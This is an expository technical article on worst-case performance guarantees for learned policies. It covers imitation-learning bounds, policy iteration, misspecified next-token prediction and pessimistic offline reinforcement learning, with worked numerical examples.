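# Worst-case performance guarantees for learned policies

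## What a performance guarantee for a learned policy says

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. A learned policy is produced by training, in which an algorithm searches for a rule that scores well on some objective. Robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models that choose the next word are examples. Testing shows how such a policy behaves in the situations the testers tried. A performance guarantee extends beyond those situations. It is a theorem that, under listed assumptions, the policy's value falls short of a comparator's value by no more than a known amount or factor. The comparator may be the best possible policy, a human expert or the policy already in use.

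The stated objective is the quantity that training or evaluation uses, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it from data. The true objective is what the designers or users care about.

### One guarantee, taken apart

In imitation learning, an algorithm trains a policy on records of an expert at work, with no scores attached. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee for the plainest method. From a fixed list of N candidate policies, the algorithm picks the one that gives the highest probability to the actions the expert took. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the records contain n complete runs, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R. Write J for the expected total reward of a run. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

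J(expert) − J(learned) ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n.

The left-hand side is the suboptimality of the learned policy. With R = 1, a thousand candidates, a thousand runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.085. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises it only to 0.14, because the bound grows with the logarithm of N. With a thousand candidates and only a hundred runs, the bound is 0.85, which is nearly uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

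This theorem applies to the policy that an exact search over the list selects, so it doesn't cover a network whose training stopped halfway. The objective is a reward that the learner never sees, and the bound holds for every reward function whose totals stay between 0 and R.

The comparator is the expert, who may perform poorly. If the expert earns 0.4 and the best policy would earn 0.9, a perfect imitator still earns 0.5 less than the best policy. The expert must also be one of the candidate policies, an assumption that theorists call realisability.

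The bound is worst-case in the sense that it holds for every combination of environment, reward function and expert. It does not guarantee performance on each individual input, because J is an average over the chance events of a run, including where the run starts. It also does not cover cases where the environment changes between the collection of the records and the policy's use. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the training data, so with δ = 0.05, up to one data set in twenty may yield a policy that breaks the bound.

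### The setting, and the distance between policies

Most of these theorems are stated for a Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The value of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how many steps ahead still matter.

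Suppose a machine can run slowly or fast. Running it slowly earns 0.6 a step and never damages it. Running it fast earns 1 a step but breaks it with probability 1/4 each time, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the effective horizon is five steps, and always running slowly has value 0.6 × 5 = 3. Always running fast has value 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, where each term is the previous one multiplied by the survival probability (0.75) and the discount (0.8). With γ = 0.5 the order flips, to 1.2 for slow and 1.6 for fast, so the choice of discount is part of the objective.

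The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. Slow running puts all its weight on the working machine, while fast running puts 0.5 there and 0.5 on the broken one. A policy's value equals its average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ (*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). For fast running that is 0.5 × 1 / 0.2 = 2.5, as before. Occupancy also shows what can be learned from data. Records of slow running contain no instance of fast running, so they give no coverage of the fast policy.

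Many guarantees hold only for policies close to a known reference policy, often the model before fine-tuning. Suppose the reference policy runs the machine fast 10% of the time and the new policy does so 50% of the time. Two measures of this difference are common.

- KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, new over reference, under the new policy: 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51.
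- Chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of that ratio from 1, under the reference: 0.1 · (5 − 1)² + 0.9 · (0.56 − 1)² = 1.78.

If the reference ran fast only 1% of the time, KL would roughly triple to 1.61, while chi-squared would rise more than thirteenfold to 24.3. Chi-squared puts a much larger penalty than KL on actions that the reference rarely takes. If the reference never ran fast, both would be infinite.

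A third measure, total variation, links a divergence to a performance bound. It is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, and in the first example it is 0.4. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, expected reward under the two distributions cannot differ by more than the total variation. Chen and colleagues cite the standard result that twice the square of total variation is at most KL, which is at most chi-squared. In the example, these three values are 0.32, 0.51 and 1.78. A limit on either divergence therefore limits the change in expected reward, though often loosely. KL alone limits the one-step change to 0.51, while the actual change for this machine is 0.16.

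### Differences and ratios

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning are additive, meaning that they bound suboptimality, which is a difference. When a policy keeps changing as it learns, theorists often bound regret instead, which is the sum of the suboptimality over all rounds. If a learner gets a new machine each round and runs it fast for the first ten rounds and slowly in every later round, its regret is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

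Researchers who study approximation algorithms, which are used to find good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly, prefer the approximation ratio. This is the worst-case factor between the optimum and the result, where 1 is perfect and larger is worse. Distortion is also a ratio, and it compares average user utility with the best achievable.

A ratio depends on where the objective's zero is set. Values of 1 and 2 have a ratio of 2. Adding 9 to both gives 10 and 11, which have a ratio of 1.1, though the difference is still 1 and nobody would choose differently between them. The machine example shows the same effect, and also the reverse, where the difference changes but the ratio doesn't.

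| Change to the rewards | Value, slow | Value, fast | Suboptimality of fast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Add 1 to every step | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| Multiply by 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Subtract 0.6 from every step | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | meaningless |

The last row shows why theorems about ratios require non-negative values. The third shows that an additive bound needs a known scale, which R provides in the imitation guarantee. Neither form is safer in general. An additive bound of 0.085 is useless if the best policy earns only 0.05, whereas a ratio of 2 still guarantees half of that. But if doing nothing has a value of 10 and the best policy has a value of 11, a policy that does no better than doing nothing still satisfies a guaranteed ratio of 1.1.

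In a well-known case from graph theory, the shift destroys a guarantee entirely. The vertex cover problem is to find a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The independent set problem is to find a large set of points with no link between any two of them. The points outside a cover form an independent set, so the two optimal sizes add up to the number of points, a relation that *Classifying Approximation Algorithms* (2021) gives as a formula. An exact solution to one problem therefore solves the other, but an approximation guarantee does not carry over. A simple algorithm achieves ratio 2 for vertex cover by picking links that share no endpoint with those already picked, until none remain, and taking both ends of each. For independent set, *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* reports that no fast algorithm achieves any constant ratio unless P = NP,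 which most computer scientists think is false.

For example, if 100 points are joined in 50 separate pairs, the smallest vertex cover has 50 points. The algorithm takes all 100, which is within its factor of 2, but this leaves an independent set of size zero where 50 was possible. By contrast, *Efficient parameterized approximation* (2025) notes that a method whose only error on vertex cover is additive has the same additive error on independent set, so a cover five points too large leaves an independent set five points too small.

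One fix is to measure both the best value and the result from the worst feasible value, using the ratio (best − worst)/(result − worst). If the worst value is 0, the result is 1 and the best is 2, the ratio is 2. Adding 9 to all three values leaves it unchanged, since (11 − 9)/(10 − 9) is also 2. No function of the result and the optimum alone has this stability. This fix requires knowing the worst value, which is rarely possible for a policy in an open-ended environment.

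### Averages, high probability and every input

A policy can have a low average loss and still lose a lot on a few inputs. For example, a policy that loses nothing on 990 out of 1,000 inputs and loses 10 on each of the others has a mean loss of 0.1 and a worst loss of 10.

Bounds that hold with high probability over the training data, which Chen and colleagues call by their usual name, "probably approximately correct", can be converted into bounds on the average over training data without becoming much weaker. In the imitation example, the loss is at most 0.085 except with probability 0.05, and never more than 1, so the mean is at most 0.135. Converting a bound on the average into a high-probability bound weakens it more. If the mean loss against an optimal policy is 0.01, the chance that a given training run produces a loss of 0.1 or more is at most one in ten. Regret bounds can also be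 converted into high-probability bounds under suitable conditions.

Bounding the loss on a single input from the average is much harder. Suppose that the comparator is optimal, so that no input has a negative loss, and that the mean loss is 0.085. An input that turns up one time in a hundred could then have a loss as high as 0.085/0.01 = 8.5. That exceeds the whole range of the reward, so the bound gives no information about inputs this rare. Some stronger theorems in reinforcement learning bound the error at every starting state at once, but even these average over what happens after the start. A strict guarantee for every input allows no averaging over inputs and usually needs a different kind of method.

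### Where the loss comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the shortfall of a trained predictor into three terms. Expected risk is the average loss on fresh data. Compare four predictors: the best imaginable, the best within the family that the training can express, the one in the family that fits the training data best, and the one that the algorithm returned. Let their expected risks be 0.10, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.18. The steps between them are then

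- approximation error, 0.03, from a family that is too small;
- estimation error, 0.04, from too little data;
- optimisation error, 0.01, from an incomplete search.

The same split works for policies, with value in place of risk. In the imitation guarantee, the first term is zero because the expert is among the candidate policies, and the last is zero because the search is exact. The guarantee's formula bounds the rest.

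The terms trade off against one another. A larger family lowers approximation error but tends to raise estimation error. A less precise search saves computing time, which can be used to process more data. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one random example at a time, gives the best results on new data when computing time is the limit, even though it is among the worst of the methods they compared at minimising the training loss.

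The third term can be negative. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a classifier with more parameters than training examples, trained on noisy labels. The classifier can fit such data perfectly, and gradient descent then keeps enlarging its parameters without limit. The paper proves that the classifier's expected risk grows to infinity if training continues indefinitely, but that if training stops at the right moment, the risk approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows. That moment depends on the true parameters, so the theorem does not provide a practical way to choose when to stop.

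A wrong objective is a fourth source of loss that the split doesn't include. All three terms use the same stated objective, so if it doesn't match the true objective, all three can be zero and the bound still won't guarantee the performance people wanted.

Some writers on AI safety call the belief that training yields a model which satisfies its stated objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue that it fails in realistic conditions because the first three errors guarantee a deviation, however well the objective is written. Part of this argument is a theorem. The split into errors is an identity, and the total cannot be negative because no predictor does better than the best possible one. The sum of estimation and optimisation error cannot be negative either, as long as the returned predictor belongs to the family.

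The total can be zero. If the list holds two deterministic policies and one of them is an optimal expert, a single record in which they act differently is enough to identify the expert, and the learned policy then has no loss. But Foster and colleagues showed that for any number of demonstrations n and any run length H, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every imitation algorithm can face an expected loss of at least a constant times H/n. Two candidates can be enough because, if they differ only after a start that occurs on average once in n runs, n records miss that start about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess.

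The rest is a judgement about practice. It is very plausible for a large model trained on finite data with a search that nobody runs to the end, because reaching the exact optimum would be a remarkable coincidence. But it does not specify how large the deviation is, and a suboptimality of 0.001 and one of 0.5 both count as failures to satisfy the objective. The same writers also recommend a principled limit on optimisation, by stopping early or by restricting what a model can represent. The three errors alone do not support that, since a smaller model family cannot reduce approximation error, and early stopping helps in the classifier example because it improves the stated objective. Their case for a limit depends on the fourth source of loss.

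## How small errors at each step add up over a long task

Training usually controls errors at single decisions, such as a slightly wrong estimate of an action's value or a small chance of departing from an expert, but a guarantee concerns the value of a whole run. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved a formula, now called the performance difference lemma, that connects the two.

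### The performance difference lemma

Write V_π(s) for the value of following policy π from state s, and Q_π(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is what a single departure from π gains or loses. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = [average of A_π(s, a) under the occupancy measure of π′] / (1 − γ).

To derive this, take a run of π′ with states s₀, s₁, … and rewards r₀, r₁, …. Its discounted total reward equals

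V_π(s₀) + Σ γ^t · [r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t)],

because all the V_π terms cancel. Given the state and action at time t, the bracket has expected value A_π(s_t, a_t). Averaging over runs turns the first term into J(π) and the sum into the right-hand side of the lemma.

We can check this with the machine that can run slowly or fast. With γ = 0.8, running slowly has value 3 while the machine works and 0 once it has broken. One fast step followed by slow running has value 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 3 = 2.8, so the fast step has advantage 2.8 − 3 = −0.2. Always running fast spends half its occupancy on the working machine, so the average advantage is −0.1. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.2 gives −0.5, which is the value of always running fast, 2.5, minus the value of always running slowly, 3.

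The lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, but an algorithm that has not yet tried the new policy has data only from the old one. Under slow running the machine always works, so averaging over the old policy's states gives −0.2 and a predicted loss of 1, twice the true loss. In other problems the estimate is too optimistic, and a change that looks good on the old policy's states does harm on the new one's.

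### Approximate policy iteration

Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy in every state, switches each state to the action that looks best, and repeats. With exact values, no round makes the policy worse, and the process ends at an optimal policy. In large problems the algorithm has to estimate the values. If the estimate of V_π is off by at most ε in any state, the algorithm may overrate one action by γε and underrate another by γε, so the action it picks can have an advantage as low as −2γε. By the lemma, such losses at every step add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ), so a single round can make the policy worse by as much as that.

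Over many rounds, let L be the largest loss against the optimum in any state. Each round shrinks L by the factor γ but adds up to 2γε/(1 − γ), so

L_new ≤ γL + 2γε/(1 − γ), and in the long run L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)².

The classical bound of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis for approximate policy iteration has two factors of 1/(1 − γ), one from the steps within a run and the other from the rounds of the algorithm. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares their 1996 version of the algorithm with others.

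With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so even a policy that earns nothing satisfies the bound. Lowering the bound to 1 requires ε to be about 0.00005, or one two-millionth of the range of values. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 and the maximum return is 10, so the bound is informative.

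According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), errors in the estimated values can make the policies themselves oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford replaced the full switch with a small one. Their algorithm keeps the current policy π and mixes in a little of a proposed policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

At each step, the new policy follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. *Safe Policy Iteration*, which extends the method, explains that small changes help because similar policies visit similar states, which makes one policy's action values a good guide to the other's performance.

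Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1 − γ, so that values lie between 0 and R, the largest reward for one step.

1. A subroutine proposes a policy π′ whose average advantage over π, on the states that π visits, is within ε of the largest possible.
2. The algorithm runs π to estimate this average advantage, A, to within ε/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, the algorithm stops and returns π.
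4. Otherwise it subtracts ε/3 from the estimate to be safe, sets α to (1 − γ)/4R times the result, mixes the policies and starts again.

Each mixing step is guaranteed to help. Let m be the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any state. The gain is at least

α/(1 − γ) · [A − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term grows in proportion to α because π′ acts in that share of the steps. Harm arises only if an earlier action from π′ has already taken the run somewhere π would not have gone. The probability that π′ has acted before step t is 1 − (1 − α)^t, roughly αt when α is small. Since π′ also acts at step t itself with probability α, the penalty is of order α². A small enough α therefore always leaves a net gain. With α = (1 − γ)A/4R, the gain is at least A²/8R.

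For R = 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the formula gives a step size of α = 0.00025, so the new policy takes only one action in 4,000 from the proposal. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Since the value cannot exceed R and every update raises it by at least ε²/72R, the algorithm stops within 72R²/ε² rounds. With high probability, no policy then has an average advantage of 2ε or more on the states the returned policy visits. The returned policy can still be far from optimal, because by the lemma its gap to an optimal policy depends on the advantages in the states the optimal policy visits. Kakade and Langford bound this gap by 2ε/(1 − γ) times a mismatch ratio, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal policy's visit frequency to the returned policy's.

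That ratio can be very large. In one example, 50 states form a chain with the goal at the end, and two of the three actions lead away from it. A random policy needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal, so its data contain no reward and no sign of which actions are good. The algorithm therefore starts its runs from a wide spread of states, and the improvement guarantee applies to runs from those starts. This requires a simulator or some other way to place the learner in a chosen state.

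If the estimated advantages are off by 0.01 on average, on the scale where values reach 100, the final gap is at most 4 times the mismatch ratio. With a ratio of 5, the gap is at most 20, compared with the classical bound of 198 for an error of the same size. The error here is also an average over visited states, which is easier to control than the worst error in any state. But the limit on the number of rounds rises to 1.8 billion. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* also reports that no version of the method yet kept the guarantee of improvement at every step when using function approximation, such as neural networks.

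### Copying an expert

In imitation, the comparator is an expert and the error is a chance of choosing a different action. Consider a task of T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the learned policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, averaged over the steps. The expected number of departures along an expert run is Tε, so the chance of at least one is no more than Tε. Until the first departure the learner and the expert follow the same path. Afterwards the learner may be in situations that the records do not contain, and it can lose up to T. Hence

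J(expert) − J(learned) ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

Ross and Bagnell established this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is a loss of 10 out of 100, although the expected number of departures from the expert is only 0.1. A policy can lose that much if it departs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards, and the first mistake forfeits all reward. Its average error over the 100 steps is still 0.001.

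*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. By the paper's formula, a predictor that errs with probability 0.001 when it is given the correct previous item makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items when it is given its own previous prediction instead.

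The quadratic loss arises because ε measures the error on the expert's states. Suppose instead that the learner errs with average probability ε on the states it reaches itself. The performance difference lemma, with the expert as the baseline and a sum over T steps in place of the division by 1 − γ, then gives

J(expert) − J(learned) ≤ uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small u means the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

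Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to achieve low error on the states the learner itself reaches. The algorithm first trains a policy on expert runs. It then lets the policy act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains on everything. After on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies loses no more than uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy in the class on all the states collected. This guarantee assumes unlimited runs in each round and a training loss that is bounded and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds needed rises to the order of u²T².

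For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the main term depends on u:

| Situation | u | Bound uTε |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs one step's reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| One fast step on the machine, with a slow-running expert | 14.45 | 1.4 |
| A mistake forfeits everything | 100 | 10 |

The middle row assumes no discounting. Slow running earns 60 over 100 steps, while one fast step followed by 99 slow ones earns 1 + 0.75 × 59.4 = 45.55 on average. DAgger's guarantee in the last row is no better than the guarantee for plain copying. The constant in the theorem could exceed the 0.1 in the first row, but the constant shrinks with more rounds.

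The comparison also makes DAgger look better than it is by using the same ε throughout. DAgger's data include situations such as skids, where a policy class may copy a driver less well than it does on an ordinary road. DAgger also needs an expert to label situations that the learner has created, which may be expensive or unsafe.

### When copying avoids the quadratic loss

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for plain copying, 8R · ln(2N/δ)/n, does not contain the length of the run, which they write as H. If every step can earn up to 1, R can be as large as H, and the loss grows linearly with H. This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which remains tight for a given per-step error. The older analysis showed that n recorded runs bring the per-step error down to about ln(N)/n, and then multiplied that error by the square of the length. Foster and colleagues showed that the chance of departing from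 the expert anywhere in a run is also of order ln(N)/n, and the loss is at most R times that chance.

The proof uses the fact that, for a deterministic expert, the probability that learner and expert disagree somewhere in a run is the same whether the runs come from the expert or the learner. This is because the two paths coincide until the first disagreement. A bound on this probability for the expert's runs therefore also holds for the learner's.

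Picking the candidate that makes the records most probable means minimising the logarithmic loss, the sum of −ln p over the recorded actions, where p is the probability the candidate gives each action. If the expert is in the policy class, the bound does not depend on H as long as ln N does not grow with H. Policies that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, can meet that condition. If each step has its own policy, ln N grows in proportion to H, and the lost reward again grows with the square of H when every step carries a reward. DAgger can help in that case, because a version that uses the logarithmic loss has u in its bound instead of R.

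Randomness in the expert also weakens the guarantee. The main term becomes proportional to √(σ² · ln(N/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. Halving the loss then takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many. If every step carries a reward, learning a useful policy can take on the order of H² runs, even with only two candidate policies. The same lower bound applies to methods that query the expert during training.

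Querying the expert still helps on some problems. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any error is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger matches the expert's value on this task after a few episodes, while offline methods that return a policy from the class need far more data.

In one set of experiments, learners copied expert controllers for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. Each learner used the same network architecture as its expert, and rewards were scaled to keep the expert's total fixed. Loss showed no significant rise as runs grew longer. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, loss increased with length, but so did a rough measure of the expert network's complexity. This fits the theory, because the bound depends on the size of the class needed to represent the expert.

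The result can fail when the expert is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if noise corrupts a share η of the actions in a task of H steps, the difference between two policies can be about 1/(1 − η)^H times harder to detect in the noisy records. With 1% noise, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. In the worst case, no method that relies only on recorded runs can avoid this exponential growth. The paper argues instead for on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own runs.

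### When the policy class does not contain the expert

A small model trained on text from a large one, or from the internet, usually cannot reproduce its source exactly. Theorists call this misspecification. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how misspecification affects next-token prediction, a special case of copying in which each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word) to a text of H tokens.

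They measure the difference between two distributions by the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible texts, where p and q are the two probabilities of a text. If a reward for the whole text lies between 0 and 1, the loss in expected reward is at most the square root of this distance. The guarantee they seek has the form

D²(learned, expert) ≤ C · D²(best candidate, expert) + an error that vanishes as the data grow.

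The approximation ratio C limits how many times larger the learned policy's squared distance can be than the best candidate's. Suppose the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.00001, which limits its loss to about 0.003. With C = 1,000, the learned policy's squared distance may reach 0.01 and its loss 0.1. With C = 100,000, the bound on the loss is 1, so the guarantee is useless even though the best candidate is nearly perfect.

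For the ordinary logarithmic loss, C can be infinite because a candidate that gives probability zero to one recorded token receives an infinite penalty, however good it is elsewhere. If the expert's probability for a token is never more than W times a candidate's, C is at most of order H · log W / δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Growth with H is unavoidable for this loss. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed problems in which the best candidate has squared distance at most ε², but training selects one at a distance of order ε²H, up to a constant ceiling, even with unlimited data.

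They also found methods with better ratios, listed here without constant factors.

| Method | Ratio C | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | H · log W / δ | Probability ratios of at most W |
| The same, trained on several parts of the data, with a robust choice among the results | H · log W | Probability ratios of at most W |
| Logarithmic loss with some of the expert's probability mixed into each candidate's | H · log(Hn) / δ | The expert's probability for every recorded token |
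| Learning in blocks of K tokens | H/K | Two possible tokens, a simple model class, and data and time that grow very fast with K |
| ρ-estimator | constant | A search that is impractical for large classes |

The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues took from earlier work in statistics, compares candidates in pairs by the probabilities they assign to whole texts. It passes each probability ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate the result, and selects the candidate that does best in its worst comparison. Its constant ratio shows that the data contain enough information to keep the ratio from growing with H, so the remaining obstacle is computation.

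Rohatgi and colleagues proved limits on methods that need less computation. Any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token has a ratio of at least order H on some problem whose policies share no parameters between steps. In that construction, however, the best candidate's squared distance is 2^(−H), about one in a billion at H = 30. Multiplying so small a number by 30 does no practical harm, and they leave finding a stronger example as an open question. Their example for the logarithmic loss does not have this weakness.

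The other limit applies to every efficient algorithm for a simple class of models, in which fixed features and a list of weights determine each token's probability. It assumes that it is hard to find a hidden set of bits from examples that show, with some errors, whether an odd number of those bits are 1. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of H. A ratio of √H is still possible, and learners can do better if they see the expert's probabilities, as a small model can when it learns from a large one.

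Learning in blocks improves the ratio but takes more computing time. For any fixed K, it runs in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with K. When K is the cube root of H, the ratio falls to order H^(2/3), and the computing time is nearly exponential in H^(2/3). For 1,000 tokens, that means blocks of 10 and a ratio of about 100 instead of 1,000.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) points out that whether the ratio grows with H also depends on the measure of distance. The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences for its tokens, and the logarithmic loss has the same structure. With unlimited data, training therefore selects the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the expert, so the ratio in that measure is 1. But if the divergence is equal at each token, even the best candidate's total grows with H, and KL can be infinite where the Hellinger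 distance is tiny. Foster and colleagues' bound for misspecified classes similarly contains no H, but it requires a small chi-squared divergence between the expert's runs and the best candidate's.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitators that can stop when conditions change, measures misspecification by the chance that a candidate departs from the expert at any point in a run. That chance can also increase with the length of the run, H. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) explicitly gives the same caution about its own guarantees for training a student model from a teacher. Those guarantees contain no explicit factor of H, but they assume limits on how far the probabilities of whole runs differ, and those limits may grow with H.

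## What a fixed set of past data can guarantee

Hospitals, schools and online shops hold records of past decisions and their results, and they often cannot test a half-trained policy on people. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone. Unlike imitation, it uses the recorded rewards, so it can aim to beat the policy that produced the records, called the behaviour policy. But the algorithm cannot check a promising action by trying it.

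### Coverage

Suppose an algorithm's value estimates are exact on 99% of the recorded state-action pairs and 5 too high on the other 1%. The average error over the data is 0.05. But training favours actions whose values are overestimated, and the average error is 5 for a policy that visits only that 1%.

The coverage coefficient κ of a policy limits this effect. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, of the policy's occupancy to the data's:

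κ = max over (s, a) of d_policy(s, a) / d_data(s, a).

The average of any non-negative error under the policy's occupancy is at most κ times its average over the data. In the example, κ is 100 and the average error over the data is 0.05, so the average error under the policy's occupancy is at most 100 × 0.05 = 5.

For the machine that can run slowly or fast, suppose γ = 0.8 and the behaviour policy runs it fast 10% of the time. The machine is then working for 91% of the data's occupancy, including 9% when it is running fast. Always running slowly has κ = 1.2, and always running fast has κ = 5.5. If the behaviour policy runs the machine fast only 1% of the time, κ for always running fast rises to about 50, and if it never does, κ is infinite.

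Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how this coefficient enters a value estimate. The Bellman error at a state and action is the estimate there minus the reward and the discounted estimate one step later. It is zero everywhere if the estimate is exact. The predicted value of a policy minus its true value equals its average Bellman error, under the policy's own occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. The size of this difference is therefore at most

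√(κ · mean squared Bellman error on the data) / (1 − γ).

With a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound for always running the machine fast is 0.59 when κ = 5.5 and 1.78 when κ = 50.5. The true value is 2.5.

An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs a small κ for every candidate, because any of them could be overrated. Few data sets are varied enough to meet this condition. If a task consists of 20 binary choices and every choice leads to a new situation, there are about a million paths, and at least one of them appears in no more than one run in a million.

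### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, observed with random noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain the good action N − 1 times and the bad one once. Choosing the action with the higher observed average selects the bad one with probability at least 7.5%, however large N is, because noise can push its single observation above the good action's average.

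Pessimistic learning subtracts a margin from each average before comparing them. With A actions and n_a records of action a, the margin is

b_a = √(2 ln(4A/δ) / n_a).

For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.10 for the good action and 3.19 for the bad one. The bad action would now be chosen only if its single observation exceeded about 4.1, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 data sets.

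The proof takes three inequalities. With high probability, every true average lies within its margin of the observed one. Let c be the comparator and a the chosen action. The true reward of c is at most its lowered estimate plus 2b_c. The lowered estimate of c is at most that of a, because the algorithm chose a. The lowered estimate of a is at most its true reward. Hence

reward(c) − reward(a) ≤ 2b_c.

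The bound no longer includes the margin of the chosen action. Overrating a poorly covered action can no longer do harm, and underrating it does harm only if it is the comparator, so the data need to cover only the comparator.

The same idea works for tasks with many steps. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse does the following:

1. It counts how often each pair of state and action appears in the records.
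2. It estimates the probability of each next state from the observed frequencies.
3. Starting from zero, it repeatedly sets the value of each pair to the reward plus the discounted average of the estimated next values, minus a margin. It raises any negative result to zero. The margin shrinks as the count grows and is larger when the next values vary more.
4. In each state it takes the action with the highest resulting value.

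The margins exceed the estimation errors, so the final estimate is never above the true value of the returned policy. The estimate loses at most twice the margin at each step along the optimal policy's path, so the total loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average margin under the optimal policy's occupancy.

The resulting guarantee is that the suboptimality is at most ε if the number of records N is at least of order

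S · κ / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

where S is the number of states and κ belongs to the optimal policy. The formula leaves out a constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of at least 1/2, and records that are independent single steps from one fixed distribution. It holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and bounds the loss averaged over starting states. The algorithm does not need to know κ. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

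With 1,000 states, κ = 2 and γ = 0.9, keeping the loss within a tenth of the range of values takes about two million records, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, it takes 20 million. With 50 actions, the full table of transition probabilities has 50 million entries, so the guarantee can hold even when there is too little data to estimate the table.

For problems with too many states to count, Jiang and Xie describe a version that keeps every value function consistent with the records, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them predicts, and picks the policy with the highest score. If F is the set of value functions, Π the set of policies and V the largest possible return, the loss against a comparator is of order

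V/(1 − γ) · √(κ · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n).

The comparator can be any policy in the set, so the bound can be informative even when the records do not cover the optimal policy. Suppose the records are split evenly between an action worth 0 and one worth 0.5, and never contain a third action worth 1. The behaviour policy earns 0.25, and with enough records a pessimistic learner is almost certain to earn 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with a proof that if κ is infinite for the optimal policy, no algorithm can guarantee to beat the behaviour policy. That can be true in the worst case, but the example shows that it does not hold for every data set.

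Pessimism can also be too cautious. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead maximises the average value over plausible models of the environment, weighted by their probability given the data. It constructs a problem with two plausible models where the policy with the best worst case is provably suboptimal. But this average depends on the probabilities assigned to the models before seeing the data, and a poor choice can remove the protection of a worst-case bound.

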